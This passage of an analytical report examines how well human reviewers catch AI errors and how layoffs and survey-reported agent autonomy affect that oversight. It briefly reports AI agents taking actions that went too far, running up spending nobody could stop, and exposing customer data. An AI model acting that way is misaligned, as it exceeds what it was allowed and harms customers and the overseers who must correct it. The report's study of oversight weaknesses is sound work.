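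Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Breaks and shorter shifts might help a reviewer whose mind wanders, but would do less for one who is alert and has come to expect that nothing is wrong.

Adding reviewers does not always help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in blood images. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote missed more. If three reviewers each catch 48.9% of errors independently, a majority vote catches only 48.4%. A company could instead take a second look whenever any of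 the three objects. That would catch 87% of errors if the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, but reviewers who all expect to find nothing will tend to miss the same cases. It would also produce many more false alarms.

Planted test cases are a more promising remedy. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The app mixed in test images and told users the right answer after each one. Users missed fewer cancerous cells when half the test images showed them than when 20% did, but they also raised more false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found a similar benefit among 102 students searching for a letter. Airport security already uses a similar method, projecting images of fake weapons into scanned bags.

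The method has two drawbacks for a company short of money. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, the planted cases added 50 searches to every 250, a fifth more work. In their later experiments, the benefit was largely limited to targets like the planted ones, so a company would mostly get better at catching the AI errors it already expected.

Most of this research concerns images, and reading an insurance claim is a different task, but the coding study found a similar pattern. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came straight after one where the tests had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but someone who reviews a good AI system will see correct work nearly all the time. A third of the tasks in the coding study had a hidden fault, and half the requests in Hossain and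 colleagues' study were unsafe. In the invented example, only 2% of cases are wrong, so real reviewers might well catch fewer than 12 of the 20 wrong cases.

### Less time for each case

No published trial appears to have given people different caseloads of AI output and counted the errors they missed. The drop from 12 errors caught to 7 in the example is therefore a guess.

The closest evidence is *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. They made half the estimates in each round under a time limit. The experts abandoned a correct first estimate after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting mistakes larger because the experts relied more on the AI. The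 advice also made up for some of the accuracy the experts lost when working alone under time pressure. A hurried reviewer may therefore produce better answers with AI than without it, while doing less to correct the AI.

In the coding study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the extra time probably went into repairing the fault.

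One experiment, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), varied the amount of checking directly, but its reviewer was an AI model. The model reviewed drafts containing planted errors and could look up a limited number of facts. It caught no errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine. The first lookup was by far the most valuable. If people behave similarly, halving their checking time would reduce the number of errors they catch by less than half, as in the invented example, and removing the last remaining brief check would reduce it disproportionately.

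*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people checking court cases in which the defendant had not responded. With the assistant, reviewers were 6% more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each legal requirement. A company could use better tools like this to save reviewer time without weakening the check, but the result doesn't show that it could simply double everyone's caseload.

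### When the reviewer makes the answer worse

So far, the example has counted only the errors that reviewers catch. Reviewers will also change some of the 980 decisions that the AI got right. If they change more than 12 of these, or about 1.2%, the company would make fewer mistakes with no review.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, even the group with the clearest information refused 14% of safe requests. If reviewers performed the same way on 1,000 requests, 20 of them unsafe, they would stop 15 unsafe actions and refuse 139 safe ones. With unsafe requests that rare, they would probably refuse fewer safe ones but also miss more unsafe ones. The review could still be worthwhile, because refusing a safe email usually causes a delay, while nobody can take back a leaked file. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, a company would do better without the review.

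The broadest evidence for this objection is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which combines 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Their 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found a shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern does not depend on one generation of technology.

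These averages do not show that companies should dismiss their reviewers. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and the experiments covered many kinds of joint work, not just review. The comparison also uses whichever turned out to perform better, the person or the AI, but a manager has to know in advance which that will be. An average score can also hide rare disasters, so a reviewer who makes routine answers slightly worse may still be worth employing if she prevents one catastrophic payment.

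In a related argument about governments, the policy scholar Ben Green wrote in 2022 that people are often unable to do what oversight rules expect of them, so the rules can legitimise a flawed system by making it look safe. He wanted agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. After halving its team, the invented company could likewise make its system look safe by truthfully promising customers that a person reviews every case, even though that person misses 13 out of 20 errors.

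Both arguments are good reasons to drop a review that has failed a fair test, preferably one with planted errors, but they don't justify cutting reviewers because a company is short of money when it has never measured what they catch.

### Cheaper ways to check

Auditing a random sample costs less than reviewing everything. The two remaining reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of 96 cases a day instead of one minute on all 1,000. Each day's sample would contain only about two errors, so nearly all the day's errors would still reach customers. But in ten working days the reviewers would carefully examine 960 cases and learn roughly how often the AI is wrong. Sampling suits decisions that the company can correct later.

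Auditors miss errors too. An auditor who recognises every error she sees has a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one in 200 cases if she checks 600 cases. If she recognises only 60% of errors, that chance falls to 84%, and she needs to check about 1,000 cases to bring it back to 95%.

A second AI system can also do some of the checking. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This fits Catalini and colleagues' warning that AI systems share blind spots, though the shared blind spot here was small.

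A person and an AI checker work best together when they miss different things. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60%. Together they would miss only 8% if their mistakes were unrelated, but they would miss more if the person saw the AI's verdict first and relied on it, a tendency called automation bias.

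Suppose the invented company adds a checker that flags 100 of its 1,000 daily cases, including 14 of the 20 errors. Its two reviewers would then have more than nine minutes for each flagged case, and errors would make up 14% of what they read instead of 2%. They might catch 12 or 13 errors, as many as the original four reviewers. But if the checker flagged 500 cases, the reviewers would have less than two minutes for each, and most of the advantage would disappear. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we cannot tell from the 71% catch rate alone how many reviewers such a system would replace.

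Reviewers who looked only at the cases a checker flagged would miss the errors in the other cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food benefits, compared reviewing only AI-flagged cases with combining that review and ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached a target error rate with review of flagged cases alone, and 25 did with both kinds of review. Even when the AI flagged all of those errors, the figures rose only to 21 and 27, because it could not detect some types of error.

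Companies can also reserve people for unusual or risky cases. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this was a correlation. One group in Yan's study used a similar arrangement, in which a model approved eight routine actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to a person. These participants blocked an average of 54% of the seven, compared with 60% for participants who reviewed all 18 actions, but the difference could be due to chance.

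Such an arrangement depends on people keeping skills they rarely use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires, and suggests a second human review for actions with serious consequences. A company might need to give its reviewers some routine cases purely for practice, which would reduce the savings.

Oversight also requires someone who can stop the system, but none of these experiments tested that. Participants judged one task or case at a time and never had to decide whether the AI as a whole had become unsafe. Whoever makes that decision needs to know how the error rate is changing across thousands of cases, and regular audits are one of the few ways to find out.

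## Which companies cut staff for AI, and what state their finances were in

Two of the largest job cuts of 2025 came from companies in very different financial positions. The chipmaker Intel cut 33,900 jobs between January and October, more than any other technology company. Intel cited a need to reduce costs after years of technical and financial setbacks, according to IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025). Microsoft cut 19,215 jobs over the same period, in a year when it reported a profit of more than $100 billion. Technology companies worldwide had cut over 184,000 jobs by October, and about 50,000 of those cuts were directly related to AI and automation.

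If financial trouble drives companies to replace people with AI, the companies behind those 50,000 cuts should more typically be struggling firms like Intel than profitable ones like Microsoft. A list of the biggest cuts can't show whether this is true, because big companies make the biggest cuts whatever their finances. A fair test would compare companies that cut staff with similar companies that did not.

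### Faster borrowing and slower profit growth

In late 2025, analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs matched layoff announcements to the companies' accounts and share prices, as Clifford (2025) reports in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*. Most of the recent increase in announcements came from companies that gave harmless-sounding reasons, such as restructuring around automation. But investment, debt and interest costs had grown faster that year at companies that had recently announced layoffs than at others in the same industries, and profits had grown more slowly. The analysts suspected that some of these companies were really cutting staff to offset higher interest bills and weaker profits.

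This is the best evidence that financial pressure is behind some of the layoffs that companies attribute to technology, but it doesn't show that the companies were in distress, because the analysts compared how fast debt was growing, not how large it was. Suppose a company with $10 billion of assets and $1 billion of debt borrows another $500 million to build data centres. Its debt grows by 50%, but its ratio of debt to assets rises only from 0.10 to 0.14. If it earns $800 million and pays $90 million in interest, its profit covers the interest almost nine times. Judged by debt growth alone, it would look much like a company that had borrowed to stay in business.

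The faster growth in investment suggests that many of these companies could still raise money, since a firm short of cash usually postpones investment. Ken Matos, an organisational psychologist at the hiring platform HiBob, told CBS News that companies are "moving labor dollars into tech investment". If so, people would lose their jobs to free up money for AI, even before it could do their work. A review team might be as likely to be cut at a company buying computing as at one struggling to pay interest, because cutting its salaries would free money for either.

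Goldman's findings also cover layoffs in general, including some that had nothing to do with AI. Companies' own explanations do not reliably show which layoffs were related to AI. By mid-2025, technology companies' layoff emails often mentioned AI, Fortune (2025) reported. But Brendon Bernard, an economist at the job site Indeed, observed that technology job postings had moved much like those in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests a generally weak job market. Employers have cited AI more often since then. In March and April 2026, it was the reason US employers gave most often, for 36,831 job cuts in total, according to data from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026).

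### Profitable companies that cut anyway

Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, two days before it reported a quarterly profit of $21.2 billion. Even at $200,000 each, keeping those employees for a year would have cost $2.8 billion, or 13% of that quarter's profit. The company's head of personnel mentioned AI when announcing the cuts. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told analysts that he wanted to change the company's culture, and that neither money nor, for the moment, AI was the main reason for the cuts.

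The payments company Block cut about 4,000 people, nearly half its staff, in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that the business was strong and that AI tools let smaller teams do more. He had an incentive to present the cuts that way, but Block's gross profit was growing.

These cases are compatible with Goldman's findings, since a company can earn billions and still have slower profit growth than its competitors. They show that companies that were not short of cash still cut staff and cited AI as the reason. However, these companies are famous, and cuts at small firms seldom make the news.

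### Large firms expect the cuts, and small firms lack the money

Surveys cover some of those smaller firms. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 734 US financial executives around the end of 2025 how AI was affecting their companies (*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, 2026). Half said AI would not replace any roles, 44% described at least some replacement, and 6% were unsure.

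Weighted to resemble the US economy, the respondents' forecasts amounted to a loss of about 500,000 jobs to AI in 2026, or less than 0.4% of the total, with a margin of error from roughly 260,000 to 740,000. Companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their workforce by 0.7% on average, while smaller ones expected it to add a few jobs. Most of the expected losses were in finance and high-skill services.

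Baslandze and colleagues compared companies mainly by size and industry, not by how much they owed. A later survey from the same project, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, asked 517 executives in August and September 2026 about their companies' finances. The Richmond Fed (2026) concluded that firms in aggregate "are not meaningfully financially constrained", with important qualifications for smaller ones. *CFO survey signals rising rate fears as small firm stress mounts* (Once, 2026) reports that 20% of small firms had constraints severe enough to stop them covering costs or pursuing new opportunities, compared with about 10% of larger firms.

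Together, the two surveys suggest that a shortage of money is not the main reason for AI job cuts. Small firms are twice as likely as large firms to be short of finance, yet they expect AI to add jobs, while large firms expect to cut them.

Company size is only a rough measure of finances, though. Large companies also use more AI, with median planned spending of $300,000 in 2026 compared with $12,500 at small ones, and they planned larger reductions in routine clerical work. Among companies of the same size, those short of money may still be more likely to cut staff. Neither survey's published results include that comparison.

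A shortage of money seems to drive job cuts generally. In the later survey, 12% of the 517 firms were reducing headcount or leaving vacancies unfilled, and over half of those blamed financial constraints. That 12% is only 62 firms, but a survey in February and March 2026 also found that layoffs were rare and typically due to financial constraints, Connect Money reported. A company in trouble may therefore lose staff who review AI output in an ordinary round of savings that nobody describes as an AI layoff. If two of its ten reviewers resign and it doesn't replace them, the load on each remaining reviewer rises by 25%.

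The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in mid-September, after the executives answered, so financing may also have become tighter. Even before the increase, 42% of firms that were holding back on investment cited poor financing conditions or a need to preserve cash, up from 32% six months earlier.

### What executives believe AI saves

A company that overestimates how much work AI has taken over can cut too many jobs. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, executives reported that AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025, but their answers about revenue and employment implied a gain of only 0.6%.

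For 2026, executives expected a 3.0% gain in output per worker, but their forecasts of revenue and employment implied a gain of 1.8%. Baslandze and colleagues calculated the lower figure by subtracting the change in employment that executives attributed to AI from the change in revenue they attributed to it. For example, a company that credited AI with 1% more revenue and 0.5% fewer employees would have an implied gain of 1.5%.

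Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay, because companies are still learning to use AI and better products take time to bring in revenue. The implied gain for 2026 matches the gain executives perceived in 2025, as we would expect from a one-year delay. But the 2026 figure was a forecast, and neither figure comes from company accounts, so optimism could explain both.

An error of this size does little damage if a company spreads the cuts widely. A company with 1,000 employees that believes AI has saved 3% of their work might dismiss 30 people. If the true saving is 1%, the remaining 970 have to do the work of 990, about 2% more each. But if all 30 come from a review team of 100, and AI has saved only ten reviewers' worth of work, the remaining 70 have to do the work of 90, about 29% more each.

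Job losses were more evident at companies that adopted AI to improve efficiency or reduce labour costs. But companies that saw cutting labour costs as an important reason to use AI did not report reliably larger productivity gains. Companies that wanted AI to improve their products or help them reach customers reported larger gains. These are correlations between executives' answers, and savings from reorganising work may take longer to appear.

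### Whether investors reward the cuts

A manager under earnings pressure has a reason to announce AI job cuts if doing so will raise the share price. The economist Gregory Daco told CBS News that presenting cuts as part of an AI strategy may look better to investors than admitting to weak demand or rising costs. Restructuring announcements have long tended to lift share prices. Clifford describes executives who now talk openly about needing fewer people.

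Goldman's analysts found that announcing layoffs no longer raised a company's share price in 2025. Shares fell by 2% on average after such announcements, and fell further when the company cited restructuring. The analysts suggested that investors did not believe the stated reasons.

The shares may have fallen because the layoff announcements revealed that sales were weaker than investors had thought, even if the layoffs themselves increased the companies' value. If that news lowered a company's value by 3% and the expected savings raised it by 1%, its shares would fall by 2%. Without the layoffs, they would have fallen by 3% once the news came out. A manager who already knew about the weak sales could therefore be right that cutting staff helped the share price.

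CNBC tracked the share prices of 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI, and on May 15, 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day they announced the cuts, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading Lower* (2026). Nike had fallen by about 35%, Salesforce by about 32% and the freelance marketplace Fiverr by 54%.

Shares fell at 13 of the 23 companies, but that shows very little, because 13 or more would fall about a third of the time if each share were equally likely to rise or fall. The average drop of around 25% covers only those 13. If the other ten had risen by 32.5% on average, an equal investment in each of the 23 companies would have broken even.

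CNBC's count also has no comparison group. Nike and Salesforce, for example, each face problems in their own markets that have nothing to do with layoffs. A fair test would compare each company with competitors that kept their staff, over the same dates. The time since the announcement varies by company, and a longer period gives other events more time to affect the share price.

Some companies have done well from announcing staff cuts for AI, including Block, whose shares jumped afterward. Overall, managers have no good reason, on the evidence, to expect a reward, but those who do expect one may cut staff anyway. This could put pressure on human oversight even at companies with no debt.

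### Whether the cuts reached people who check

Total job cuts are a poor measure of lost oversight, because a company can dismiss thousands of salespeople and keep every reviewer. Baslandze and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They asked executives which roles AI would replace and which it would enhance, then sorted the answers into occupational groups. Several of the groups include people whose job is to check work.

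| Occupational group | Checking jobs within it | Mentions of replacement for every ten of enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | Auditing clerks | 20 |
| Business and financial | Accountants and auditors | 8 |
| Computing | Software testers and quality assurance analysts | 6 |
| Production | Quality control inspectors | 3 |

Executives mostly expected AI to help people in the more skilled of these groups, which is mildly reassuring, but the groups are broad. Testers are grouped with programmers, so an executive who expects AI to replace programmers raises the figure for testers too. The figures also count mentions rather than jobs, so a bank replacing 500 auditors counts the same as a shop replacing one. "Enhancement" can also lead to job cuts, because if AI lets each tester do twice as much, a company may decide it needs half as many.

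Meta's job cuts reached the employees who assessed how changes to its apps might affect users' privacy and safety before release. In May 2025, NPR reported that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep people for new or complex problems. That October, it cut jobs in the department responsible for the assessments and told staff that more of the work was now automated.

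Meta had earned more than $60 billion the year before, so it could easily have afforded to keep these reviewers. Automating routine approvals may be sensible, as it is for insurance requests that are nearly always approved. How safe this is depends on how well the software recognises risky changes, and Meta has not published the evidence outsiders would need to judge that.

### Ford's return to experienced engineers

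Ford has admitted that it relied too heavily on automated quality control. Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said in June 2026 that the company had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a good car (Quartz, 2026). Some of Ford's most experienced engineers had left before the company could build their knowledge into the automated systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*.

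Over three years, Ford put about 350 veteran engineers to work on the problem. GoAuto reports that Ford brought back, hired or promoted them, and that some came from its suppliers, although many headlines described them as rehired. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that they run compulsory weekly design reviews to find likely failures before a part reaches the factory, train junior staff, and reprogram AI tools that were not working well.

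Ford still uses an AI system with more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants to look for faults such as loose hoses and electrical connections. When the system finds one, it alerts a worker, who can correct the fault before the part moves on. Ford now combines automated inspection for simple, repeated faults with human review of designs, where a mistake can affect every car of a model.

Ford had a strong financial reason to change course. By mid-2024, recalls were costing it $4.8 billion a year, according to Rogelberg. If each veteran engineer costs $200,000 a year, all 350 cost $70 million, which a 1.5% reduction in recall costs would cover. Ford pays for many of the defects that its checks miss, just as CVS paid for wrongly approved requests.

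The results so far are encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much the engineers contributed. In June 2026, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality, up from tenth the year before. The engineers were only part of a broader effort to improve quality, and Ford credits both AI and their expertise. Recall numbers have been slower to improve, partly because recalls often involve cars designed years earlier. Ford had issued a record number by July 2025, but that count is also an imperfect measure of quality. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, pointed out that the US road-safety regulator had been pressuring Ford, as LaReau (2025) reported in *Ford has spent 18 months trying to fix quality problem*.

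Ford has said only that it relied too much on automated systems and that experienced people left. The case is often retold as Ford dismissing its inspectors, replacing them with AI and regretting it, which goes further than Ford's own account. Ford has not said that it laid people off to save money, or when the shift to automation began, so the decision can't be matched to its finances. It was profitable in 2023 and 2024, while it was bringing experienced engineers back. Even with its resources, Ford spent three years rebuilding the expertise it had lost, so the case is better evidence of how long such repairs take than of why companies cut staff.

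### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had stopped hiring because it expected AI to do the work. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, ended the freeze and began adding staff so that customers could always speak to a person. Clifford quotes him as saying this was critical to the company's brand.

Klarna's finances were much weaker than Ford's. It made a profit of only $21 million in 2024, after a large loss in 2023, and lost $99 million in the first quarter of 2025. It was also preparing to go public. Despite its losses, it spent more on staff where it thought customers would notice, perhaps because unhappy customers would have made it less attractive to investors.

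Commonwealth Bank of Australia was in no financial difficulty when it announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and managers were having to answer phones, and it took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. In August, shortly after reporting a record annual profit of more than A$10 billion, the bank apologised and reversed the decision, admitting that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs.

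The staff at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank answered customers' questions and were not employed to review AI decisions. They still matter to oversight, because a customer who calls about a wrong charge may be the first to reveal that an automated system is making mistakes. A company that cuts the staff who take those calls loses some of its warnings of such errors.

All three companies reversed course after problems that they or their customers could easily see. Ford had to repair cars, Klarna's customers wanted to speak to people, and customers kept calling Commonwealth Bank. An insurer that wrongly refuses claims would face much less pressure to rehire its reviewers, because patients seldom appeal.

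## What surveys say about human review of deployed AI

Companies seldom publish how many people check their AI, so the broadest evidence comes from surveys of managers. In 2026, most companies in these surveys still had people approve or supervise at least some of what their AI agents did, though many planned to drop that approval for some tasks. Consultancies, technology companies and trade publications ran or paid for most of the surveys. The questions usually covered rules and plans rather than how much time reviewers spend on checks.

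### How much companies let agents do alone

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June 2026. At organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents said they were expanding their use of AI agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. Companies that reported the largest gains from AI were more likely to have worked out how and when a person needs to check AI output. But a company with such a rule may still employ very few people to carry it out.

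In 2024, McKinsey asked the more useful question of how much AI output people checked. IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows* reports that 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees reviewed everything it produced before use, and a similar share said they reviewed 20% or less. The figures are old, but they show that the amount of checking varied widely among companies that could all say they had human review.

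Bain, another consultancy, surveyed 951 companies in 2026. Only 7% ran fully autonomous agents, while 38% required human approval. Another 32% let agents work within set limits and brought in a person for cases the agent could not handle confidently. Allianz's pet claims system would probably belong in this last group, since it pays simple claims and passes uncertain ones to staff. A company whose agent referred one case in 1,000 would also belong there. A company could raise the threshold for referring a case, dismiss most of its reviewers and still give Bain the same answer.

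Other surveys also suggest that full autonomy was rare. HFS Research, working with the outsourcing company Genpact, found that nearly 80% of 545 senior executives ran agents only in assisted or supervised modes. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that most of the 1,100 technology professionals surveyed by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, worked at organisations that still limited what agents could do alone. Fortune (2025) reported that only 6% of 603 business and technology leaders surveyed in July 2025 fully trusted agents to run core business processes. Trust is a poor indicator of how companies use agents, though, because a company may deploy a system it doesn't fully trust if the savings are large enough.

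### When human approval eats the savings

Bain also found that 50% of companies that had reached their savings targets for automation let agents work within limits or with full autonomy, compared with 38% of companies that had missed them. The companies that missed their targets therefore had more human approval, which seems to contradict the idea that financial pressure removes it.

The most likely explanation is that human approval costs money. Suppose a department costs $10 million a year, and its managers promise that an agent working alone will save 15%, or $1.5 million. If people have to approve the agent's decisions at a cost of $700,000, the saving drops to 8%. The company misses its target because it kept its reviewers, and dismissing them is the most obvious way to reach the target next year. A survey taken once cannot show whether the company goes on to dismiss them.

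Bain recommends correcting the financial plan instead, and calls human oversight of consequential automated decisions "exactly the right posture right now". Readers could easily draw a different lesson from the same data, and The Decoder blames humans who "keep getting in the way" in the headline of its article *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets*.

A company can miss a savings target or a profit forecast without being in financial distress. The comparison is mainly relevant to Cyert and March's theory that a missed target leads managers to look for something to cut. Companies that had missed their targets were also more likely to name an insufficient budget as an obstacle to AI, but a small AI budget may only mean that senior managers prefer to spend elsewhere.

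### Releasing changes on automated tests alone

In June 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked 157 organisations whether they would let an AI agent deploy changes to software or systems without human review if the changes passed automated tests. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that 34% already allowed this for low-risk agents and another 33% were working towards it (66% in total, due to rounding). Only 5% fully trusted automated tests. Half had released an agent or AI feature in the past year that passed internal tests and then failed customers.

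These answers concern only the approval of changes before release. A company might let software approve small code changes and still have a person decide every insurance claim. But a faulty release can do more damage than a single faulty decision, because it affects every case that follows. Knight Capital's losses began with a release that no second technician had checked.

Checks after release were also limited. VentureBeat found that 51% of organisations monitored only whether an agent was working, such as whether it responded and how quickly, so a wrong answer delivered promptly would look normal to them. Only 23% ran automated checks on whether the agent's answers were right.

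VentureBeat repeated the survey in July with 108 organisations. The share that trusted automated tests rose from 5% (about eight respondents) to 13% (14 respondents). The share that had released a failing agent hardly changed, at 49%. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that organisations with such a failure trusted the tests less than other organisations did, but were moving faster towards release without human approval. The consultancy Renascence gives the share in the title of its summary, *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026).

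That 85% comes from only about 53 organisations, and it does not show that a failure makes a company remove people from approval. The organisations whose agents had failed may have been the heaviest users of agents. Companies that release many agents have more chances for one to fail and more reason to automate approval. If each release independently has a 5% chance of failing customers, a company with two releases has about a 10% chance of at least one failure, and a company with 20 has a 64% chance.

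The trend reversed in August. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among organisations using autonomous agents, the share that allowed release without human approval, or were building towards it, fell from 75% to 56%. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. June's 66% appears to cover all respondents, including those without such agents, and the nearest August equivalent is 47%.

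Companies probably did not change their minds this quickly. The surveys reached separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. Plumb points out that the fall was even steeper among people with the final say on AI purchases, from 88% to 61%, so a different mix of job titles cannot explain it. But fewer than 50 such people answered in July, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Reported use of OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which suggests that VentureBeat had reached a different set of companies.

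The share reporting a failure after successful tests also seems to have risen, from 50% in June to 61% in August, but part of this rise comes from a change in who was counted. August's figure leaves out organisations that did no testing before release, while June's seems to include them. Excluding them would raise June's figure to about 54%. The remaining seven-point gap could be due to chance in samples of this size.

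Spending plans are more reassuring. In August, 30% of respondents expected human review to grow more than any other area of reliability spending, compared with 21% who named automated tests. Plumb cautions that the question did not cover how much they spent, so a company with two reviewers that hires a third would count as much as one that adds 100.

### Companies that withdrew an agent

Removing approval before release is less dangerous if a company notices problems afterwards and acts on them. Sinch's *Early findings from 2,500+ enterprise leaders* reports that 74% of companies had rolled back or shut down a deployed agent that communicated with customers. Sinch, which sells communications services to businesses, surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries.

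A withdrawal shows that someone had the authority to stop an agent and used it. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 81% of companies with the most developed rules for governing AI had withdrawn an agent. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, said this is because these companies notice failures sooner. That is plausible, since a company that doesn't monitor its agents would know of fewer failures. But companies with developed rules may also run more agents and so have more to withdraw.

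Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) counts companies rather than agents, so a company that withdrew one agent out of 50 counts the same as one that withdrew its only agent. Some companies may have reported no withdrawals because they had no agents to withdraw. Only 62% of companies worldwide had agents in production, but in North America 63% reported a withdrawal and 34% reported none, leaving 3% who gave neither answer.

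The results also vary widely by country. Sinch found that 90% of companies in France had withdrawn an agent, while 38% of British leaders reported no withdrawals. Respondents may have understood the question differently, since one company might count switching an agent off for an hour to fix it as a rollback, and another might count it as routine maintenance.

Withdrawing an AI agent is a poor substitute for checking beforehand when the harm is permanent. The most common reason companies gave for withdrawing an agent was exposure of customer data, which switching the agent off cannot reverse. In 16% of cases, the company could not work out what had gone wrong. It is also unclear how financial distress would affect the withdrawal rate. A low rate could mean that the AI was working well, or that companies no longer had the staff to manage without it.

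### Paying for computing and reviewers

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 20% of respondents said their organisation had restricted AI use because of running costs. In the technology industry, the figure was 25%. These costs include charges for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Michael Chui, one of the report's writers, said the price per token had fallen but companies' use had grown faster.

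A VentureBeat survey also found that 21% of enterprises could not stop an agent's runaway spending as it happened (Plumb, 2026, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*). An agent that repeats a task all night could use up money meant for something else.

If computing and reviewers share a budget, spending more on one leaves less for the other. Suppose a company has $1 million a year for an AI service and spends $600,000 on reviewers and $400,000 on computing. If computing costs rise by half and the budget stays the same, $400,000 remains for reviewers, a third less than before. This could happen without financial distress, even at a company with no debt and growing sales.

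High running costs could also protect oversight. If a company uses its agents less, people have less output to check, and human review looks cheaper next to an expensive model. The effect depends on which cost the company cuts first. Bain found that 44% of companies planned to pay for generative AI and agents with savings from earlier automation, and those savings were often smaller than planned. If money runs short, a company may well find it easier to cut reviewers than to cancel a project its chief executive has announced.

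### What respondents know and who pays for the survey

An executive who says that a person approves every decision may be describing the company's rule rather than what happens. A survey like Bain's could have recorded Cigna's batch-signed denials as "human approval required" without the company lying, because a doctor did sign them.

Senior people answer most of these surveys, so the results may overstate how well oversight is working. Among McKinsey's respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 72% were executives or senior managers. Of that group, 31% reported that AI had made their own work harder in some way, such as through extra stress or more output than they could handle, compared with 47% of middle managers and other employees. Technical knowledge seems to matter too. Kobie (2026), in *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*, reports that people with technical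 skills were the most pessimistic about autonomous AI.

Surveys of ordinary workers come closer to showing what people do in practice. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that, of more than 1,000 employed Americans, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. But many respondents were probably using a chatbot for their own tasks, where a mistake may affect only an internal email, so we can infer little about staff whose job is to review an insurer's decisions.

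| Survey | Who answered | Who ran or paid for it | What the answers mostly describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels | McKinsey, which sells advice on AI | Rules, use and plans |
| Bain | 951 companies | Bain, which sells advice on automation | How much autonomy agents have |
| VentureBeat | 157 readers and panel members in June, fewer later | VentureBeat, a news site that sells research | Permission to release changes |
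| Sinch | 2,527 decision-makers | Sinch, which sells communications services | Past withdrawals of agents |
| HFS Research | 545 senior executives | HFS with Genpact, which runs clients' business processes | How closely people supervise agents |
| Fortune | 603 business and technology leaders | Workato and Amazon Web Services, which sell automation and computing | Trust in agents |
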